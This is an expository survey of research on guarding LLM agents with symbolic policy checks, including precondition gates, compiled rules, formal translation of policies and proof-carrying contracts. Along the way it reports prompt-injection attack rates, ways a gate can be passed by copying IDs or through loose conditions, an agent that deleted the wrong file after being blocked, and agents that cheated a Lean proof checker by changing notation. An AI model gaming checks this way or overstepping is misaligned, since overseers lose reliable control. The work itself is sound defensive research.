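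Of the 93 enforceable rules, 61 need only a check on a single tool call, so they are ordinary preconditions. Most of the others need a fixed reply format, a confirmation step in the program or a prewritten message. Only five need temporal logic or a record of where information flows.

The researchers then ran agents with and without these checks:

| Benchmark and model | Runs that broke an enforceable rule, no checks | Tasks completed, no checks | Tasks completed, with checks |
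|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench airline, GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| τ²-bench airline, GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| CAR-bench, GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| MedAgentBench, GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

The checks reduce violations of these rules to zero by construction, as with Agent-C. It is more informative that the agents completed at least as many tasks with the checks as without them, although the two airline gains could be due to chance. Some checks have a weakness because they rely on information from the model. For example, the checked version of the airline's cancellation tool takes the customer's ID as an extra argument and compares it with the ticket owner's ID. The model fills in that argument, so it could pass the check by copying the owner's ID, unless something else ties the ID to the person in the conversation.

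The trials provide no evidence about the 33 rules that code couldn't enforce. Hong and colleagues found four recurring types among them: rules about tone, rules against making things up, rules about the order in which to ask for information, and rules that need common sense to apply.

### Five sources of difficulty

Those four types come from policies for narrow jobs. If ordinary requests are included, it is more useful to sort the hard cases by what a programmer would need in order to write the check:

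| Difficulty | Example | What the programmer lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluative term | Book a hotel that suits a family | A measurable standard |
| Several defensible readings | Get a yes before making changes | A decision about which reading applies |
| Duty about what the agent says | Give no information that the user or the tools didn't supply | A reliable way to compare a message's meaning with the record |
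| Unstated exception | Refund only delivered orders | The cases that nobody mentioned |
| Open goal | Sort out my inbox | A description of the finished state |

One request can involve several of these difficulties. A hotel database may list cots and swimming pools, but no field records whether a hotel suits a family, and two families could reasonably disagree about the same hotel.

Rules about what an agent says are hard to write as preconditions because a gate checks only tool calls. A developer could make sending a message a tool call, but the gate would then have to judge the text. Yu and colleagues tested their gate against 140 attacks on a travel agent, and five succeeded. Four of these only required the agent to tell the user to visit a particular place, so the gate had no call to refuse. Mistakes in what an agent says can also cost money, as in a 2024 case cited by Hong and colleagues,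 where Air Canada had to pay a customer its chatbot had misled.

The delivery rule has an unstated exception. If the courier loses Ana's parcel, its status never becomes "delivered", so the gate blocks a refund that the shop would want to pay. This closely resembles the qualification problem, except that the unlisted circumstance makes a forbidden action right instead of making a permitted action fail.

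### One clause, two violation rates

A rule that looks precise can still have more than one reading. CAR-bench requires the agent to list the details of certain actions and get an explicit yes before performing them. An early version of Hong and colleagues' study, *Symbolic Guardrails for Domain-Specific Agents*, said this rule "does not admit a plausible alternative interpretation". The later version says only that it is verifiable. τ²-bench's airline policy similarly requires the agent to "list the action details and obtain explicit user confirmation (yes)" before it updates the booking database.

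Suppose a customer wants to add a bag and change a passenger's name. The agent lists both changes, the customer says yes, and the agent makes two calls. If the rule requires a separate yes for each change, this one covers only the bag, and the name change breaks the rule. The agent has complied if a single yes can cover the whole list. Requiring a yes for each change protects customers better, but many people would find a second request for the same permission absurd.

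In the NOMOS evaluation, Yu and colleagues measured how much the choice matters. An airline agent with no gate made 353 changes over 250 runs:

| | Per-change reading | Batch reading |
|---|---|---|
| Airline changes that broke a rule, no gate | 66.3% (234) | 36.8% (about 130) |
| Airline changes that broke a rule, with gate | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Shop changes that broke a rule, no gate | 30.8% | 13.6% |
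| Shop changes that broke a rule, with gate | 6.9% | 5.3% |

About 104 of the airline agent's changes therefore count as violations under one reading of a single clause but not under the other. The gate reduced violations on both readings, but how much it raised the share of shop runs that completed the task without breaking a rule depends on the reading. On the per-change reading, that share rose from 41.0% to 47.8%. On the batch reading, it rose from 47.1% to 47.8%, which could easily be chance.

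Yu and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 judge 160 calls, chosen to include many suspected violations. Its judgment differed from their checker's on 77. The records showed that the model had got a fact wrong in 30 of these cases, but another 43 were disagreements about what the confirmation clause means. Of those 43, 24 concerned batches and 19 concerned whether the agent had properly listed the details first, which the checker does not test because the researchers consider it impossible for a program to verify.

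The clause also does not specify what happens when a change fails. In one run, a customer confirmed a booking, the tool rejected it because of a data-format error, and the agent tried again. The gate refused the second attempt because the first had used up the confirmation. The agent then passed the customer to a person without completing the booking.

### Why preconditions can't express a goal

Preconditions, like Schneider's monitors, can block a refund that isn't owed, but they can't make the agent pay one that is. An agent that does nothing therefore satisfies every precondition, and a benchmark can even count it as successful. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) calculated that an agent which stops immediately would pass 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks and 6% of its shop tasks. As Im points out for the later version, the correct response in many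 tasks is to refuse, which leaves the database unchanged, so a well-explained refusal and silence get the same score.

With a gate, an airline agent built on Llama-3.3-70B made 28 changes in 250 runs, down from 413, and its success rate rose from 22.8% to 46.8%. The gate prevented many wrong changes. But if the do-nothing score is similar on τ²-bench, the agent did worse without the gate than an agent that never acted, and only moderately better with it.

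The obvious remedy is to state the goal formally too, as a planner requires. For "sort out my inbox", someone might write:

```
(:goal (forall (?m - message)
         (not (in-inbox ?m))))
```

The quickest way to reach this goal is to delete every message. If a precondition forbids deleting unread mail, the planner archives it instead, and the user misses a bill. More preconditions would rule out more bad plans, but the goal would still leave out what the user probably wanted, such as replies to people waiting for them. τ-bench's scoring has the same flaw. Its formal goal is "The database is in the correct final state", and an agent can meet it on 38% of airline tasks by ignoring the customer.

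A useful specification therefore needs both constraints and an open goal. The constraints can often be complete enough to rely on, because a shop can list the few ways its tools could do serious harm. But the user may not know the details of the goal until they see a draft. For an inbox, it would be sensible to let the agent propose changes and to enforce only a rule that it deletes nothing without approval.

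### Settling an ambiguity with an example

Autoformalization is the automatic translation of ordinary language into formal statements. A model doing this translation may choose one reading of an ambiguous rule without flagging the ambiguity. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali, 2026) distinguishes this problem from mistranslation. For "x is positive", the formula x < 0 is wrong. But people use "positive" for both x > 0 and x ≥ 0, so either could be a faithful translation, and checking the formula against the sentence more carefully won't show which one the writer meant.

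Their tool, Monty, translates statements about what a piece of Java code should do:

1. A language model writes several candidate formulas.
2. A test generator runs the code on many inputs to find out whether each formula holds.
3. A language model describes each formula in ordinary language and scores how well its clauses match those of the original sentence. Monty discards formulas with low scores.
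4. Monty keeps the best-matching formula that the code satisfies and the best-matching one that it violates.
5. If both exist, Monty looks for a specific case in which they give different answers and asks the user about it.

Step 4 differs from the usual practice of assuming that the statement is true of the code. A tool that made this assumption would resolve an ambiguity to match what the code already does, which could hide a bug.

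A shop could use the same kind of question. Suppose its policy allows returns "within 30 days of delivery", which could be translated as days ≤ 30 or days < 30. The two differ only on the thirtieth day, so the tool could ask the manager, "A parcel arrived on 1 June. Can the customer return it on 1 July?" The manager can answer without reading a formula. Asking whether one yes covers two changes would similarly settle the confirmation clause. With eight candidate readings, three questions could be enough if each answer ruled out half of those left.

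On 416 statements, the first formula from the small model Qwen2.5-Coder was correct 75.0% of the time, while the formulas Monty returned were correct 91.6% of the time. Most of this improvement came from withholding doubtful answers, which Monty did for about one statement in six. It translated 75.7% of all statements correctly, almost the same share as the model's first attempts. The benefit is smaller for stronger models. On a subset of the statements, Claude Opus 4.8's first answers were correct 90.6% of the time, and Monty raised this to 92.6%.

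The questions contributed little to these results. For each of the two main models, the evaluation counted at most 16 usable cases among 541 statements, and a program that knew the right answer played the user. The statements were also about well-defined things, such as the size of a list, so a shop's policy would probably need more questions.

Other researchers look for ambiguity by translating the same sentence repeatedly. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) describes a test on 64 requirements for a dialysis machine. A model translated each requirement five times, and a solver found that the versions were not equivalent for 12 requirements. One pair gave different thresholds for flows of "0 to 200" and "200 to 400" millilitres per minute, which leaves it unclear which threshold applies at exactly 200. After clarification, all 64 produced consistent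 translations. Consistent translations may still not match what the engineers intended, and the method misses any ambiguity that the model resolves the same way every time.

*ClarifySTL* (2026) translates the rival formulas back into ordinary language, so that a model can compare them and ask the user a targeted question.

All these methods need candidate formulas to compare, so they work best for rules with several defensible readings. They help much less with a goal like "suits a family". If a parent rejects a hotel because it is next to a nightclub, that reveals a consideration that may be missing from every candidate, and the next hotel may reveal another. Questions about known cases also cannot uncover an exception that the tool's candidates leave out and the manager has not thought of.

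### What a sharper rule costs

Hong and colleagues' reply to such difficulties is that designers can often change the rule. Their example is an airline policy that forbids the agent to offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it. Code can't reliably decide what counts as asking, but it can search for a word. The two versions of the study suggest slightly different replacements, and neither matches the original:

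| Customer's message | Did the customer ask? | Tool unlocks if the message mentions "compensation" | Tool unlocks if the message is exactly "compensation" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I want compensation for the delay" | Yes | Yes | No |
| "You owe me money for the delay" | Yes | No | No |
| "I don't want compensation, just a new flight" | No | Yes | No |

The exact match never unlocks the tool by mistake in these cases, but it also keeps the tool locked for both customers who did ask. Both replacements control the compensation tool, whereas the original rule is about making an offer, so an agent could still promise a voucher in conversation and then be unable to issue it.

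A better replacement for an evaluative term is often a record that the right person has made the judgement. For example, "the hotel suits the family" becomes "the parent approved this hotel at this price", which a gate can check if the approval comes from the parent's own message. However, each request for approval interrupts the person, and people who have to approve everything may stop reading what they approve.

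A strict replacement can also block most of an agent's useful work. Yu and colleagues wrote policies for AgentDojo's four domains whose main rule was roughly that the agent may send things only to recipients the user has named. Payments could also go to people the user had paid before. This is a checkable substitute for "do only what the user wants", and it stopped nearly all the attacks:

| Domain | Successful attacks, no gate | Successful attacks, with gate | Ordinary tasks completed, no gate | Ordinary tasks completed, with gate |
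|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 46.5% | 0% | 79.2% | 70.8% |
| Travel | 10.0% | 3.6% | 75.0% | 70.0% |
| Workspace | 7.3% | 0% | 87.5% | 65.0% |
| Slack | 70.5% | 0% | 90.5% | 14.3% |

The losses in banking and travel could be due to chance, but the other two are too large for that. Slack users often ask an agent to act on something it has to look up, such as an article that a colleague posted. The rule can't distinguish a link that the agent looked up for the user from one that an attacker planted. Even in banking, the gate blocked a bill payment that the user had requested, because the account number appeared only in the bill.

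The number of rules enforced also matters. Hong and colleagues enforced 23 of their 88 medical rules, and their agent completed more tasks than before. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) had models translate a larger part of the same policy into rules, then checked recorded runs of ordinary tasks against them. The rules would have blocked 94% to 100% of the runs in which the agent tried to change a record. They present this as a measure of how much of the policy their rules cover. But unless the agents complied after a refusal, almost no one using this system could have updated a medical record. Some agents might have complied, since two of the rules that fired most often require only that the agent restate who the patient is and get confirmation.

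Whether a strict rule is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong action would do compared with a wrong refusal. Requiring a person's approval may suit large refunds, but requiring it for every message would make the agent pointless. Where a strict rule would refuse too much, designers often use another model to judge the vague condition, which reduces needless refusals but gives up the guarantee a strict rule provides. Mondl and colleagues warn that if rules are too narrow, developers end up disabling the protection entirely.

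## What goes wrong when written policies are compiled into checks?

Even when code could enforce a rule, someone has to translate the written policy into a check. Doing this by hand is slow, and every change to the policy creates more work, so several research groups now have language models do it. A programmer told to authenticate customers before any action would know to exempt the authentication step itself. If a model leaves out that exemption, the check will block authentication too, because it applies the rule exactly as the model wrote it.

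### From a clause to a rule

NOMOS, the gate from Yu and colleagues, gets its rules from a compiler with four passes:

1. **Parse.** Code splits the policy into clauses and records the section each one came from.
2. **Extract.** A language model turns each clause into candidate rules. It does this five times, because its output varies even with random sampling switched off.
3. **Resolve.** Code repairs or rejects candidates that cannot work, merges duplicates and keeps the rules that most of the five attempts produced.
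4. **Materialize.** Code writes out the surviving rules, each with its source sentence, and a report of every repair and rejection.

A rule consists of a condition and a list of tools to block while that condition holds. The model can only choose conditions from a list that a person has written, with 34 entries for three service domains. An earlier version let the model phrase rules freely, and some of those rules blocked what the policy permitted.

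For each condition, the person also records which tools can clear it and which arguments it reads. The third pass uses only these two tables plus the candidate rules and the tools' definitions. It does not read the policy text or call a model.

### The authentication deadlock

From the clause in τ²-bench's shop policy about authenticating the customer first, the model produced a rule that blocks every tool while the customer is unauthenticated. The table follows a customer who wants to return an order:

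| Proposed call | Rule as extracted | Rule after repair |
|---|---|---|
| open the order | refused | refused |
| find the customer by email | refused | runs, and authenticates the customer |
| open the order | refused | runs |
| return the items | refused | runs, if the other rules allow it |

With the extracted rule, no conversation could get past its first tool call, because the rule blocked even the tools that could clear its condition. The repaired rule exempts those tools, which here are the two that look up a customer, and still blocks the others it covered.

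This check tests only one rule at a time. Suppose the shop also required the agent to open an order before searching for its owner. The agent would then have to authenticate the customer before opening the order, but could not authenticate the customer until the order was open. The check would miss this because neither rule alone blocks a tool needed to satisfy its own condition. Yu and colleagues wrote two rules with this flaw, and their gate loaded both without reporting an error. A classical planner could detect the problem if the shop wrote both rules as preconditions in an action model, because no plan would reach a refund.

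### How many candidate rules were defective?

The third pass found five kinds of structural defect, meaning that the rule names real tools but can't work properly:

| Defect | Airline (79 candidates) | Shop (53 candidates) |
|---|---|---|
| Rule blocks the tools that would clear it | 0 | 4 |
| Rule demands confirmation for merely reading data | 5 | 0 |
| Condition reads an argument that the tool doesn't have | 8 | 1 |
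| No tool in the domain can ever clear the condition | 5 | 0 |
| Rule covers every tool and can't be narrowed down | 11 | 2 |
| **Total** | **29 (37%)** | **7 (13%)** |

These percentages count candidates from all five attempts, so the same mistake can be counted several times. After merging and voting, only ten airline rules and five shop rules remained.

A second experiment better shows how much the checks help. Yu and colleagues extracted a new batch of candidates and compiled it with and without the third pass. Every rule could work when they included the pass, but without it, 8 of the 14 airline rules and 3 of the 5 shop rules could never have worked.

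A stronger model made some of the same mistakes. Six of its 91 airline candidates read arguments that their tools lacked. It also wrote a rule that required authentication before any of the airline's 14 tools could be called, although none of them performs authentication. The gate dropped that rule on loading. Otherwise, the gate would have refused every call.

### Rules that never fire

A deadlock is obvious because nothing works, but a faulty check can also fail silently. In AgentDojo's office domain, a rule against emailing strangers read an argument named `recipient`, but the email tool's argument is named `recipients`, so the rule let every message through. Five of the six pairings of a rule with its tools had this kind of fault, and attacks succeeded 7.7% of the time with the gate, compared with 7.3% without it.

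The compiler now compares the argument names and uses a broader condition when they don't match. In AgentDojo's Slack domain, two sets of rules differed only in this repair. With it, successful attacks fell from 15 in 105 to none, and the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 57.1% to 14.3%. The earlier rules had seemed to interfere less with ordinary tasks partly because some of them had no effect.

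A condition can also check less than its name suggests. One condition is supposed to establish that the user requested an action, but it only checks for signs that the user asked for some change. In one attack on the travel agent, the user had asked the agent to send an email, and that request was enough for the gate to allow a calendar event that the attacker wanted.

Another condition allows the agent to delete a file if the user's message contains the file's number. In one run, the gate blocked the agent from deleting file 11, which the user wanted deleted. The agent then deleted file 1 instead, and the gate allowed it because the message included a numbered list, which contained a "1". Blocking the first deletion did more harm than allowing it would have, and comparing tool and argument names would not have predicted that harm.

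### What the compiled rules achieved

As the last section showed, the gate cut violations from 66.3% to 2.6% of database changes on the airline tasks, and from 30.8% to 6.9% on the shop tasks if each change needs its own approval. Yu and colleagues measured this with a separate set of handwritten rules, because the gate would always look perfect if judged by its own. With the gate, the airline agent also made 116 changes instead of 353, while the shop agent made almost as many as before.

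The effect on task success was smaller:

| | No gate | With gate |
|---|---|---|
| Airline tasks, average success | 39.2% | 47.6% |
| Airline tasks, success in all five trials | 20.0% | 32.0% |
| Shop tasks, average success | 52.4% | 50.2% |
| Shop tasks, success in all four trials | 24.6% | 22.8% |

None of these differences is statistically significant by itself, but the airline improvement is significant for success in two, three or four trials. The airline scores also include credit for tasks where the right outcome is to change nothing.

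Compiling the rules caused little or no loss of quality. Average success on the airline tasks was 42.8% with 16 handwritten rules in the gate and 46.4% with the stronger model's rules.

The shop agent still broke the policy 40 times. In 21 of these cases, the compiler had written no rule for the clause the agent broke. The compiler missed two clauses, one of which was the refund example's rule about payment methods.

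The handwritten rules had not covered these cases either. Yu and colleagues noticed the gap through Claude Sonnet 4.5's review of 160 calls, described in the last section. After they added two rules to the checker, the measured violation rate with the gate rose from 3.3% to 6.9%, although the agent's behaviour had not changed. A missing rule is easy to overlook because it produces no error or refusal, and it may also be missing from the test.

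### A rule that refused nearly every correct call

A rule can also pass all the structural checks and still misstate the policy. A telecom policy required the agent to check that a bill is overdue before sending a payment request. The compiler turned this into a rule that forbids payment requests while a bill is overdue, which is the only time the agent should send one. The rule passes the structural checks because the tool exists, the condition is on the list and the arguments match.

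Yu and colleagues caught this by replaying recorded conversations of an agent running without the gate. For each rule and tool, they counted how often the rule would have refused a call in a successful run. The telecom rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests (95.9%). The same condition would have refused none of the 44 calls to the tool that restores a suspended line, so only the condition's link to the payment tool had to be removed.

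The replay requires no new tests and no model, but it needs recordings whose outcomes somebody has judged. It also gives no information about tools the agent rarely used. For example, the agent never called the airline's tool for issuing compensation certificates in a successful run.

The method flags anything above 90%, a threshold the researchers set after seeing this one case. On the airline tasks, the rules would have refused five of the six bookings in successful runs and 31 of the 43 flight changes, both below the threshold. Most of these refusals happened because the agent made a second change on a single confirmation. A high refusal rate can therefore mean that the rule is wrong or that the agent often breaks it, and someone has to look at the calls to find out which.

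### When wide coverage stops the work

Mondl and colleagues tried to compile a much larger policy, a set of 88 medical rules. Hong and colleagues had enforced 23 of them. Mondl and colleagues used Gemini 3 Pro to translate the policy into Cedar, Amazon's open-source language for writing rules about who may do what.

As in LLM-Modulo, each draft must pass both a hard and a soft critic. Here the hard critic checks for syntax errors, undefined names, conflicting rules and rules that can have no effect. The soft critic, a language model, judges whether the rules match the meaning of the text.

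The researchers replayed recorded runs through the finished rules. The table counts only the runs in which the agent tried to change a record:

| Agent's tools | Ordinary tasks: runs blocked | Adversarial tasks: runs blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Raw web requests | 89 of 89 (100%) | 34 of 34 (100%) |
| A separate tool for each operation | 79 of 84 (94%) | 33 of 33 (100%) |
| Separate tools with the 23 handwritten checks | 85 of 86 (99%) | 32 of 32 (100%) |

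These figures are weak evidence of coverage. The rules blocked ordinary requests almost as often as malicious ones, and because blocking more requests can only raise the score, a single rule forbidding every change would have scored 100% throughout.

The rules also blocked runs in which the agent only looked things up. With separate tools, they blocked 173 of the 300 ordinary runs. Of these, 79 involved a change, and the other 94 were among the 216 lookup-only runs. These totals contradict Mondl and colleagues' own statement that runs without an attempted change can't be blocked. One rule, which limits the number of queries, fired 139 times.

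The rules about restating the patient's identity and getting confirmation fired most often, 416 times each, probably on the same calls. Either the recorded agents hardly ever took these steps, or the replay failed to detect them when they did. Cedar evaluates each request separately and keeps no record of the conversation, so another component has to supply the history.

Claude Opus 4.7 copied some of the rules from the code of Hong and colleagues' server, not from the policy, to make the comparison with the handwritten checks fairer. One of these rules, about the priority of medical orders, fired 280 times.

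The more rules there are, the more precise each one needs to be. If each of 23 rules independently refused 1% of legitimate changes, about 21% of those changes would be refused by at least one rule. With 88 rules, about 59% would be. Adding rules is therefore useful only if the agent can follow them and still finish its work, which has to be tested by running the agent with the rules in force. Unlike Hong and colleagues, Mondl and colleagues did not measure task completion, so it is not known whether the additional rules make this agent safer or prevent it from doing its work.

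### Coverage and faithfulness

Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Real-World Agentic Systems*, describe FORGE, a gate whose rules a language model translates into Datalog, a logic language that derives new facts from known ones. Each rule lists the policy clauses it came from, which allows two separate checks:

- **Coverage:** every clause in the policy has at least one rule that cites it.
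- **Entailment:** every rule follows from the clauses it cites, so the translation is faithful to its source.

A translation can pass the check for faithfulness and fail the one for coverage, or the reverse. If the shop's compiler wrote only the delivery rule, that rule would be faithful, but the clauses on identification and payment methods would have no rules. If it wrote one rule for each clause but let refunds go to any card in the customer's profile, coverage would be complete but the rule about payment methods would be wrong.

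A coverage check can miss a rule that is too permissive on any sensible reading of its clause, as FORGE's own airline rules show. FORGE has a rule for the clause that requires an explicit yes, but the rule accepts a confirmation from anywhere earlier in the conversation, for any reservation. A customer who agrees to add a bag therefore also satisfies the confirmation rule for a later cancellation.

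Palumbo and colleagues prove that FORGE never allows an action that its policy forbids, provided that the gate receives every relevant fact correctly. They assume the policy correctly expresses what its author wanted, so the proof doesn't cover mistakes in translation. Other software checks for contradictory or redundant rules and lists the conditions under which an action would be allowed. The list for refunds might lack a payment method requirement, for example, but a manager would have to notice the omission.

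The size of FORGE's benefit depends heavily on the choice of tasks. According to Yu and colleagues, it raised the pass rate from 58% to 98% on six selected τ²-bench tasks, or from 52 to 88 of 90 runs. The current version of the study covers all 164 airline and shop tasks, with Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro:

| | Without FORGE | With FORGE |
|---|---|---|
| Airline tasks | 74.7% | 81.5% |
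| Shop tasks | 86.3% | 87.4% |

FORGE blocked at least one action in 33 of the 150 pairings of airline task and model. The success rate in those 33 rose by 31 percentage points, which accounts for the whole airline gain. A gate can help a lot where agents tend to break the rules, but it blocks nothing on most tasks.

Palumbo and colleagues also used FORGE to compare two policies against the attacks in AgentDojo. The broad policy refuses important actions once the agent has read anything untrustworthy. The specific policy checks whether the user requested the action and where its target came from. Both cut successful attacks from 14.1% to 0.3% or less, not counting attempts that FORGE blocked. But the agent completed only 33% of ordinary tasks under the broad policy and 63% under the specific one, compared with 84% without FORGE. Much of the broad policy's disruption of ordinary tasks was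 therefore unnecessary for security.

### Translating the rules back

Back-translation tests whether a formal rule is faithful by turning it back into ordinary language and comparing the result with the original sentence. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (Habib, Zhang and Haider, November 2026) measured how well this works for rules that control access to data in hospital, university and conference systems. No agents were involved, but the translation problem is the same.

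A fixed template turns each rule into an English sentence. A language model then judges whether the source sentence in the policy states that rule, and a person reviews any mismatch. For example, if the policy lets a user see a patient's ID number but the rule allows access to the whole record, the two sentences don't match.

The researchers inserted 650 errors into existing rules, such as the wrong person, the wrong action or a permission in place of a prohibition. Back-translation found 94.6% of them, including 109 of the 120 that gave access to too much data. An earlier set of structural tests had found only 11 of those 120, because a rule about the wrong record is still well formed.

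It also flagged 2.3% of correct permissions and 25.9% of correct rules about duties, such as notifying someone after an event. Habib and colleagues think many of the flagged duty rules reflected real mistakes in the rules they started from.

Mistakes that a model makes by itself are a better test. On 714 sentences, the researchers' own system made 31 errors. The full check sent 75 sentences to a person and caught 26 of the errors. Most of these were permissions or duties that the system had recorded only as one thing being part of another. Since there was no rule to translate back, simple pattern checks that look for words like "may" and "must" caught most of them.

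Three of the five missed errors were rules that had lost a condition, out of only four such errors in total. The sample is small, but the result is worrying because a lost condition is a missing precondition. If the policy sentence is "the agent may refund delivered orders" and the rule is "the agent may refund orders", a model asked whether the sentence states the rule could easily answer yes. None of the 650 inserted errors was a missing condition, so the 94.6% figure doesn't cover them. It would probably help to also ask whether the sentence contains any restriction that the rule lacks.

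A condition can also be lost after a correct translation. The system that enforced these rules couldn't check conditions, so the exported file granted 98 of its 715 permissions at all times, including permissions that should have ended when course registration closed. Habib and colleagues recommend a stricter export that denies these permissions unless the application checks the condition itself.

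### Which mistakes need a person?

Each kind of check finds different mistakes:

| Mistake | Example | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Rule can't work with the tools | Authentication requires authentication | Compare the rule with the tools' definitions |
| Rules block each other | The order and the customer each have to come first | Search for a plan that completes a normal task |
| Rule stops normal work | No payment requests while a bill is overdue | Replay successful runs |
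| Rule names the wrong thing | Whole record instead of ID number | Back-translation |
| Clause has no rule | Nothing restricts where refunds go | Coverage check |
| Rule has lost a condition | Any order qualifies for a refund | Person compares the rule with the policy |
| Rule fits its sentence but not its purpose | Customer can't pay for a better seat | Person who knows what the rule is for |

In the last example, from NOMOS, the airline policy forbids changes to basic economy flights, but another clause lets customers with these bookings change cabins. One tool handles both kinds of change. The compiled rule blocks that tool for every basic economy booking, so it also refuses customers who want to keep their flights and pay for an upgrade.

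The structural checks accepted this rule, and a back-translation check that looked only at the first clause would accept it too. The replay didn't flag the rule because the rule's refusals stayed below the threshold. Comparing the compiled rules with handwritten ones also missed the mistake, because the person who wrote the handwritten rules had made it too. The two sets agreed on all 228 airline calls that the compiled rules refused.

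Yu and colleagues found the problem by reviewing the calls that the gate would have refused in successful runs. This rule accounted for 15 of the 43 such calls on the airline tasks, and all 15 were attempts to change only the cabin. Someone who knew that the airline tries to sell upgrades could have spotted the mistake in a few minutes.

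## Can an agent be required to prove that each action is allowed?

The compiled rules in the last section had to list which calls to refuse, and many of the mistakes were made in writing that list. A shop could instead state only what must stay true, such as "refunds never exceed what the customer paid", and run a call only if the agent proves that the call keeps it true.

The idea comes from proof-carrying code, which George Necula described in a 1997 paper. Suppose an application needs the operating system to run a small program that picks out certain network packets. The program would run in the most privileged part of the system, where a fault could corrupt the whole machine. The application therefore supplies a formal proof that the program is safe, and the operating system checks the proof before running the program. Finding a proof can take a long search, but checking one only means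 confirming that each step follows the rules. The operating system doesn't have to trust the application, because a flawed proof fails the check whoever wrote it.

### The weakest precondition

The proof has to establish the action's weakest precondition, which is the least that must be true beforehand for the action to have the required result. For a refund that must preserve the rule "refunded ≤ paid", the weakest precondition is refunded + amount ≤ paid, which the first section derived by working backwards from the rule. Adding a $10 limit on each refund would also preserve the rule, but it would block safe refunds, such as $34 to a customer who can still be refunded $34.

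Many tools have more than one possible outcome. If R(s, s′) means that a tool can take the system from state s to state s′, the weakest precondition for a condition Q is

wp(R, Q)(s) = (some s′ has R(s, s′)) and (every s′ with R(s, s′) satisfies Q)

The first half requires at least one possible outcome. Without this requirement, a call whose tool description lists no outcomes would satisfy every rule, because there would be no outcome that could break one. The second half requires Q to hold in every possible outcome. If the payment provider may add a fee of up to $2 that counts towards the total, the customer with $34 left can get only $32.

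### A proof with every call

Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, apply this to an agent's tool calls. In their example, a family hires a travel agency's agent, whose reasoning it can't inspect, to arrange three nights away and a visa. The contract has three clauses:

- The agent may commit at most €2,000, including fees.
- The passport may go only to the consulate.
- Every hotel needs a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10.

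The agent runs inside a sandbox called the Airlock, which holds the passport and the agency's €300 fee. Each call goes through these steps:

1. The Airlock shows the agent the part of the current state that it may see.
2. The agent proposes a call and supplies a proof, which another program may have written.
3. The Airlock works out the statement that the proof must establish. It uses the clauses, what the agent has seen, and a model of the tool that lists every state the call could pass through.
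4. A small proof checker accepts or refuses the proof. If it refuses, nothing runs and the agent gets an error message.

The statement to be proved is a weakest precondition. Because the agent doesn't know the full state, the proof must also cover every state that satisfies the clauses and looks the same to the agent as the actual one.

The Airlock writes the statement itself because an agent could otherwise prove something easier. Ciliberto and colleagues cite agents that cheated a system for submitting Lean proofs by changing its notation. Changing the notation could, for example, turn the statement into "True".

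In the example session, the agent tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission. The hotel has no recorded rating, so there is no proof that the booking is allowed, and the call fails. The agent asks for a rating and gets a 5, which is recorded and returned again when it asks a second time. Later, the agent receives an email with instructions to send the passport to another address, and that call fails too. The Airlock rejects these calls without having to detect the conflict of interest or the malicious email.

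Facts can change while the agent looks for a proof. The agent therefore states how many of the Airlock's own steps may pass before the call runs, and the proof must cover every change the models allow in that time. The Airlock also rejects a proof based on information from before the agent's previous call, so the agent can't use the same remaining budget for two bookings.

### Working out the budget clause

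Suppose the agent has committed €900 and wants to book a room with the charge capped at m, including fees. According to the tool's model, the total either stays at 900 or rises to 900 + m. The budget part of the statement is therefore

900 ≤ 2,000 and 900 + m ≤ 2,000

The first inequality is true, and the second holds only if m ≤ 1,100. A cap of €1,100 is provable because it brings the total to exactly €2,000. With a cap of €1,101 the statement is false, so a correct checker accepts no proof of it. If the contract did not give the agent the running total, the proof would have to cover every total up to €2,000, and only m = 0 would be provable.

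A fixed limit of €600 per night would also keep the trip within budget, but it would refuse a €900 first night even if the next two cost €500 each, for a total of €1,900. Proof-Carrying Contracts allows all three bookings. A budget doesn't require a proof, though, because they would also pass a gate that adds up the commitments and compares the sum with €2,000, like the database guard that checked refunds.

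Proofs are more useful for rules that no program can always decide. Suppose the shop lets its agent run scripts on the order database as long as they never delete an order. No program can determine for every script whether it will delete an order, so any safe automatic gate must refuse some harmless scripts. The agent may still be able to prove that a particular script is harmless.

Ciliberto and colleagues also argue that their approach spares the contract's author from designing rules. They point out that it is easy to define a crash for a self-driving car but hard to list every situation in which accelerating leads to one. The approach removes less work than this suggests, because the Airlock has to keep the clauses true between calls by waiting, correcting something or ending the contract, and somebody must prove in advance that it can do so from every state the clauses allow. The clause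 "the car has not crashed" allows a state in which the car is one metre from a wall at 100 km/h, when nothing can prevent a crash. The author needs a clause like "the car can still stop in time", and writing it takes much of the same analysis as listing the situations in which accelerating is unsafe.

Their own example of a cloud-computing budget has a clause of this kind:

bill + charging rate × shutdown time ≤ budget

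If the budget is €100, the bill is €80, the rate is €2 a minute and shutdown takes five minutes, the left side is €90. A new job that raised the rate to €5 a minute would bring the left side to €105, so the Airlock would refuse the job even though €20 remains unspent.

### Seven assumptions

Ciliberto and colleagues prove that, whatever the agent does, the clauses hold at every instant of the contract, including halfway through a call. The agency gets its fee only if the bookings and the visa were in place when payment began. Otherwise the family gets a refund, and the refund process starts by the deadline. As with Schneider's monitors, the proof doesn't guarantee that the agent books anything.

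The result depends on seven assumptions:

| Assumption | What it means for the travel contract |
|---|---|
| Sound checker | The checker never accepts a proof of a false statement |
| Complete tool models | A booking can't lead to a state that its model leaves out |
| Safe start and control | The contract starts within its clauses, and the Airlock can keep it there between calls |
| Correct execution | The Airlock runs exactly the call that the agent proved, and only once |
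| Accurate records | Recorded commitments cover every real charge |
| Adequate clauses | The clauses rule out what the parties want to rule out |
| Isolation | The agent can't pay, book or send anything except through the Airlock |

None of them concerns the agent's honesty or skill, so the family can accept a different agent without a new argument.

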